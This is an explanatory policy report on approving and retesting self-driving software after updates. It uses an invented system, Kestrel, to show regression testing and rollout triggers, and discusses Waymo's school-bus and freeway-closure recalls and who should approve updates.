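All the regimes with an approval or permit stage require tests, but none clearly requires fixed rules that constrain a learned policy. They may require the car to stop safely when something fails, but a learned system could do that without fixed rules. Of these regimes, only the British draft addresses whose driving the training data should represent. None makes manufacturers publish which requirement takes priority when two conflict.

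### Whether neutral rules are enough for learned systems

The argument for technology-neutral rules is strong. A gap of 80 centimetres is equally dangerous to a cyclist whether an engineer typed it in or a model learned it. Rules written for one design also go out of date quickly and lead to disputes over definitions. For example, Waymo's system has separate parts that are trained together, so it would be unclear whether a special rule for end-to-end systems applied to it. The suppliers' and carmakers' associations, CLEPA and OICA, supported neutral rules in their *Industry Position on usage of AI Machine Learning* (2023). When OICA presented the paper, it said existing UN vehicle rules were still effective for machine learning as then used in vehicles. The draft mandate for the second phase of UN work also requires proposals to be technology neutral.

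OICA's statement is three years old, though, and by its own wording applies only to the systems of the time. Doubts about learned systems go back further. In a 2022 session recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), France's expert called transparency the basis for trust in AI and said it was important to be able to check that such systems work properly. The motoring federation FIA preferred narrow AI trained on labelled examples and called this a conservative position.

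The same test result supports a weaker conclusion about a learned system than about one with fixed rules, because the assessor has no written rule to read alongside the result. If a regulator accepts 3,000 clean simulated passes as enough for either kind of car, it will be less certain about the learned one.

Regulators should apply the same driving requirements to all systems but ask for more evidence when a behaviour is learned from data. They could ask who judged the examples, what happens to the gap when engineers remove the penalty for delay, whether the maker can rerun a failure on the exact version that drove, and which limits the learned policy cannot override. The Chinese drafts move towards this approach, with a common binding standard and separate guides for end-to-end systems.

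An authority can already ask such questions when it reviews a safety case. But if each authority chooses its own questions, a maker can apply to the one that asks the fewest and rely on the others to recognise the result. A shared list would prevent this. The quickest way to introduce one is to add it to the guidance that accompanies Regulation 185 and GTR 26. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says the guidance may be adopted in March 2027, and the second-phase group is due to maintain it afterwards. The guidance will not be binding, but an authority would at least have to explain why it skipped a question on the list.

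## Testing again after each change

An approval is based on tests of one version of the software, and makers replace versions often. Kestrel 4.2, the invented system on the disclosure sheet, starts slowing for cyclists too late at dusk. Suppose its maker adds dusk recordings and retrains the model. Version 4.3 fixes the problem by starting to slow at 37 metres instead of 31. But because most of the new recordings show commuters hurrying home, the car has also become less likely to let a waiting van out of a side street.

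Repairs often have such side effects, because the same internal numbers affect how much room the car leaves a cyclist, its speed at a junction and whether it gives way. Version 4.2 committed two violations in 6,300 daytime passes, but that result sets no upper bound on the violation rate of version 4.3. The maker has to treat every retrained model as a new deployment and keep the old results only for comparison.

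### Comparing two versions

Before testing, the maker should write down what changed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, is a good template for this record. For every relevant change since March 2020, the regulator asked for the date, the reason, the versions before and after, the vehicles that received the change, and whether Waymo had withdrawn the old version. With such a record, an investigator can match each incident to the software version the vehicle was running.

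Testers then look for regressions, which are faults in behaviour that used to be correct. They run both versions through the same fixed set of scenarios and compare the results scenario by scenario. Suppose each version fails 20 of 2,000 scenarios. The score hasn't changed, but if the two versions share only five failures, the new one has fixed 15 failures and introduced 15 others.

Testers create new scenarios from incidents on the road. If a car has passed a stopped school bus, testers rebuild the scene and vary it. They might use four directions of approach, two road widths, a bus with its stop arm out or only its lights flashing, and other drivers who either wait or drive past. That makes 32 scenarios. If the car can ask remote staff for help, testers should run each scenario with a right answer, a wrong answer and no answer, which makes 96. They then add all the scenarios to the frozen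 set.

Next, the maker runs the new model alongside the old one on real roads. Both models receive the same sensor data, but only the old one controls the car, a setup engineers call shadow mode. If the models disagree noticeably in, say, 400 of the 50,000 times the car passes a cyclist, reviewers can watch those 400 and judge which model proposed the better action. They should also watch a random sample of the rest, since two models trained on the same recordings may share a mistake. Like replayed recordings, shadow mode can't show what would happen if the car acted on the new model's choices.

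The maker therefore has to let the new model drive, starting with a few cars. Version 4.2's cyclist guardrail intervened once in 5,000 passes. Suppose 20 cars with version 4.3 make 8,000 passes in ten days. At the old rate, the guardrail would intervene 1.6 times on average. If the maker halts the release at six interventions, it would halt fewer than one release in 100 when the rate hasn't changed, and would almost certainly halt a release if the rate had risen tenfold. But it would catch a doubling only about one time in ten. With 200 cars and 80,000 passes, a limit of 25 interventions would catch a doubling about nine times in ten, with a false alarm in roughly one release in 45.

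The maker should set its triggers for withdrawal before the release, when it doesn't yet know which of them it will want to relax.

| Trigger for Kestrel 4.3 (invented) | Response |
|---|---|
| A car passes a stopped school bus once | Keep driverless cars off streets with school-bus stops while the buses are running |
| The cyclist guardrail intervenes six times in the first 8,000 passes | Put version 4.2 back in all 20 cars |
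| A gap to a cyclist falls below 1 metre | Add no more cars until engineers have found the cause |
| Three people complain about the same junction in a week | Review the footage within a day and rebuild the scene in simulation |

Restoring the old version helps only if the old version doesn't have the fault. If the new version was made to fix a dangerous problem in the old one, the maker may have to restrict where or when the cars drive instead.

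### School buses in Atlanta and Austin

On 22 September 2025 a Waymo car with no safety driver came out of a side street in Atlanta beside a stopped school bus. The car stopped, then drove around the front of the bus near students getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after a media report, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's cars were then covering about two million miles a week, and the regulator thought similar incidents had probably already happened.

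Waymo explained one cause in its recall filing of 10 December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have features that keep them from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had not caused this behaviour before. Then a software release dated 20 August, which most of the fleet received in mid-September, changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. After that change, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on.

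The change to prediction altered what the car did at school buses, so testers need to rerun even scenarios that seem unrelated to an update. The requirement to keep out of a bus's way conflicted with the requirement to stay stopped for it, and the wrong one took priority. It is unclear from the filing whether the new prediction method involved retraining a model, so the incidents are not evidence that learning caused the fault.

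Waymo decided on 30 October to release a fix outside its normal schedule. It installed the fix in stages between 5 and 17 November, after what the filing describes only as "successful validation". In its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), the Austin school district counted 19 violations since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo wrote on 5 November to assure the district that updates were in place. In one of these, a car drove past the bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5.20 to 9.30 am and from 3 to 7 pm.

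The cars in those five violations may still have had the old software, so the violations don't prove that the fix failed. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, and Waymo finished installing the update on 17 November. Waymo also linked only 12 citations to the fault it had repaired, which leaves at least seven of Austin's 19 violations without a published cause.

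Waymo refused to pause during school hours, and its representatives at first rejected the district's view that the cars endangered students, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. On 24 November, Topka (2025), the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked in *School Bus Follow Up Austin* whether Waymo had paused, whether it had a fix and whether it would file a recall. Waymo decided on the recall eight days later. Every affected car already had the update, so the recall did not change how the cars drove.

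The violations continued, and by late January 2026 the Austin district had documented 23 (Education Week, 2026). Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* describes a further one on 25 March. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall's remedy was adequate. It said most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, the date Waymo had reported the remedy complete. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles.

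The fix may have helped even though most of the incidents came after it. The repair was finished less than three months after the faulty release, whereas almost another year passed before NHTSA opened its query. Austin recorded 19 violations in the first three months of the school year and four more in the next ten weeks, though those weeks included the winter holidays. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*). Schools were closed for part of that period too, but later updates may well have helped. To settle the matter, NHTSA would have to publish the number of incidents and the number of stopped buses the cars met, both of which it requested from Waymo in December 2025.

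Pickford, of the school district's police, told the Texas Tribune that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning". A ticket doesn't change the cars' software. They improve only when Waymo releases a new version, which can make the whole fleet better or worse at once.

### A wrong answer from remote staff

One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US federal accident investigator, described it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped for an oncoming school bus that was picking up students. Its software sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop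 arms were out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

The NTSB has not determined the probable cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. One mistaken answer cannot explain all the other incidents, and NHTSA is still looking for the causes of those that followed the fix. The Texas Tribune reports that Waymo collected data on the district's buses in December 2025, apparently to help its cars recognise them. This suggests recognition was a concern but does not show that it caused any particular violation.

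The Austin case shows that an acceptance test has to include the remote staff. Suppose the cars ask remote agents about 1,000 real school buses a month, and the agents wrongly answer "No" once in 200 times. The fleet will then pass about five buses a month illegally, even if the driving software is perfect. The maker could require a second agent to confirm any answer that releases the car. It could also add a fixed rule that keeps the car stopped while its sensors detect an extended stop arm, whatever the agent answers, though a false detection would then leave the car stuck.

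International rules on this are at an early stage. In an October 2026 paper listed by GlobalAutoRegs, Britain suggested possible requirements for how a car should perform when it doesn't receive the remote support it expects. The requirements should also cover support that is wrong, as it was in Austin.

### Closed freeway lanes and police signals

Waymo has had a similar problem on freeways. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the cars' response to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with construction under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall. It started installing new software on 16 June and began to resume freeway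 trips on 25 June.

Citing the recall documents, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that cars entered closed lanes eight more times between 1 October and 6 November and three times on 9 November. Another car briefly drove onto the shoulder to pass police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo soon stopped freeway trips nationwide.

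On 20 November the company announced two recalls, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerns closed lanes. The other concerns cars that did not stay stopped for police hand signals at junctions, and Rivers reports that Waymo had already updated the software for this. Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. (The press count of 3,871 in The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* matches the earlier freeway recall.)

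| | School buses | Closed freeway lanes |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo decides on a recall | 2 December 2025 | 8 June 2026 |
| Vehicles | 3,067 | 3,871 |
| Waymo installs the fix | 5–17 November 2025 | 16–29 June 2026 |
| Cause Waymo gave | Software put keeping out of the bus's way above staying stopped | Software put avoiding other hazards above avoiding the construction zone, or failed to recognise the zone |
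| Incidents after the fix | More than half of those NHTSA had identified | 11 between 1 October and 9 November 2026 |
| What followed | Recall query, with cars still in service | Second recall, with cars off the freeways |

Waymo reported no collisions in the school-bus or November closed-lane incidents, and its crash record remains far better than that of average human drivers. The filings don't show whether the fault lay in a learned model, hand-written code or the link between them. But in both cases it was clear what the car should do. Texas law, for example, requires drivers to stop for a school bus showing its stop signals and to stay stopped. Waymo knew the rule and its cars still broke it, so writing down even a clear requirement does not establish that the car will follow it.

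Waymo also reported the school-bus remedy complete once it had installed the software, before the fleet had driven enough to show that it worked. Suppose a maker wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its cars now pass fewer than one stopped bus in 5,000. By the rule of three, it needs 15,000 encounters without a violation. If the fleet meets 300 stopped buses each school day, that takes 50 school days, or ten weeks of term, whereas Waymo filed its recall 23 days after the last installation. During the ten weeks of testing, the maker could put safety drivers in the cars that work near schools, so that the fleet keeps collecting encounters with someone ready to brake.

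### Who should approve an update

No federal regulator in the United States had to approve Waymo's August release or its November fix. Authorities that approve cars in advance have to decide whether each update also needs their permission. The UN's non-binding considerations of 2024, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, recommend that AI-driven updates not significantly modify certified functions unless certification resumes. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed another approach, also non-binding, to the UN working group on AI. The authority would audit the maker's AI management system, which covers the company's procedures for handling data, developing and testing models, controlling changes and monitoring cars in use. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would add to the existing management systems for safety, cyber security and software updates, and avoid re-approving each new model.

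The Dutch approach is faster. Waymo began installing its school-bus fix six days after deciding to release it. If an authority had taken 60 days to approve the fix, Austin alone could have had about 13 more violations, at its average of 1.5 a week. Slow approval also encourages makers to bundle many changes into a few large releases, which makes a new fault harder to trace. An audit can also check things that a driving test misses, such as whether engineers trained a model on the test scenarios.

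However, a company can follow a good procedure and still release a car that breaks the law. Waymo's filing describes field monitoring, review by a safety committee, validation and installation in stages. An auditor might have approved of these steps, yet most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened afterwards. Renewed certification would have required an independent test of the fix before Waymo could claim that it worked.

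The 2024 wording has its own weakness, the word "significantly", because nobody can tell whether an update is significant until they have tested it. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. A maker that classified updates by their purpose might not have considered this a change to how the car treats school buses, and so would have had no reason to seek certification.

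The better arrangement is to base the level of review on the car's measured behaviour. The authority would run its own hidden scenarios on every version before release. If the results stayed within agreed limits, and the maker had not changed the specification, the guardrails or the operational design domain, the update could go out under the audited procedures. Otherwise it would need a full assessment. An urgent repair could go out immediately, with safety drivers or restricted hours until the results arrived. Running the scenarios would take computing time and staff, but much less than assessing every model from the beginning. In the case of Kestrel 4.3, the authority would run the side-street scenarios even though the maker meant only to improve driving at dusk. The results would show that the new version gives way less often, so it would need a full assessment.
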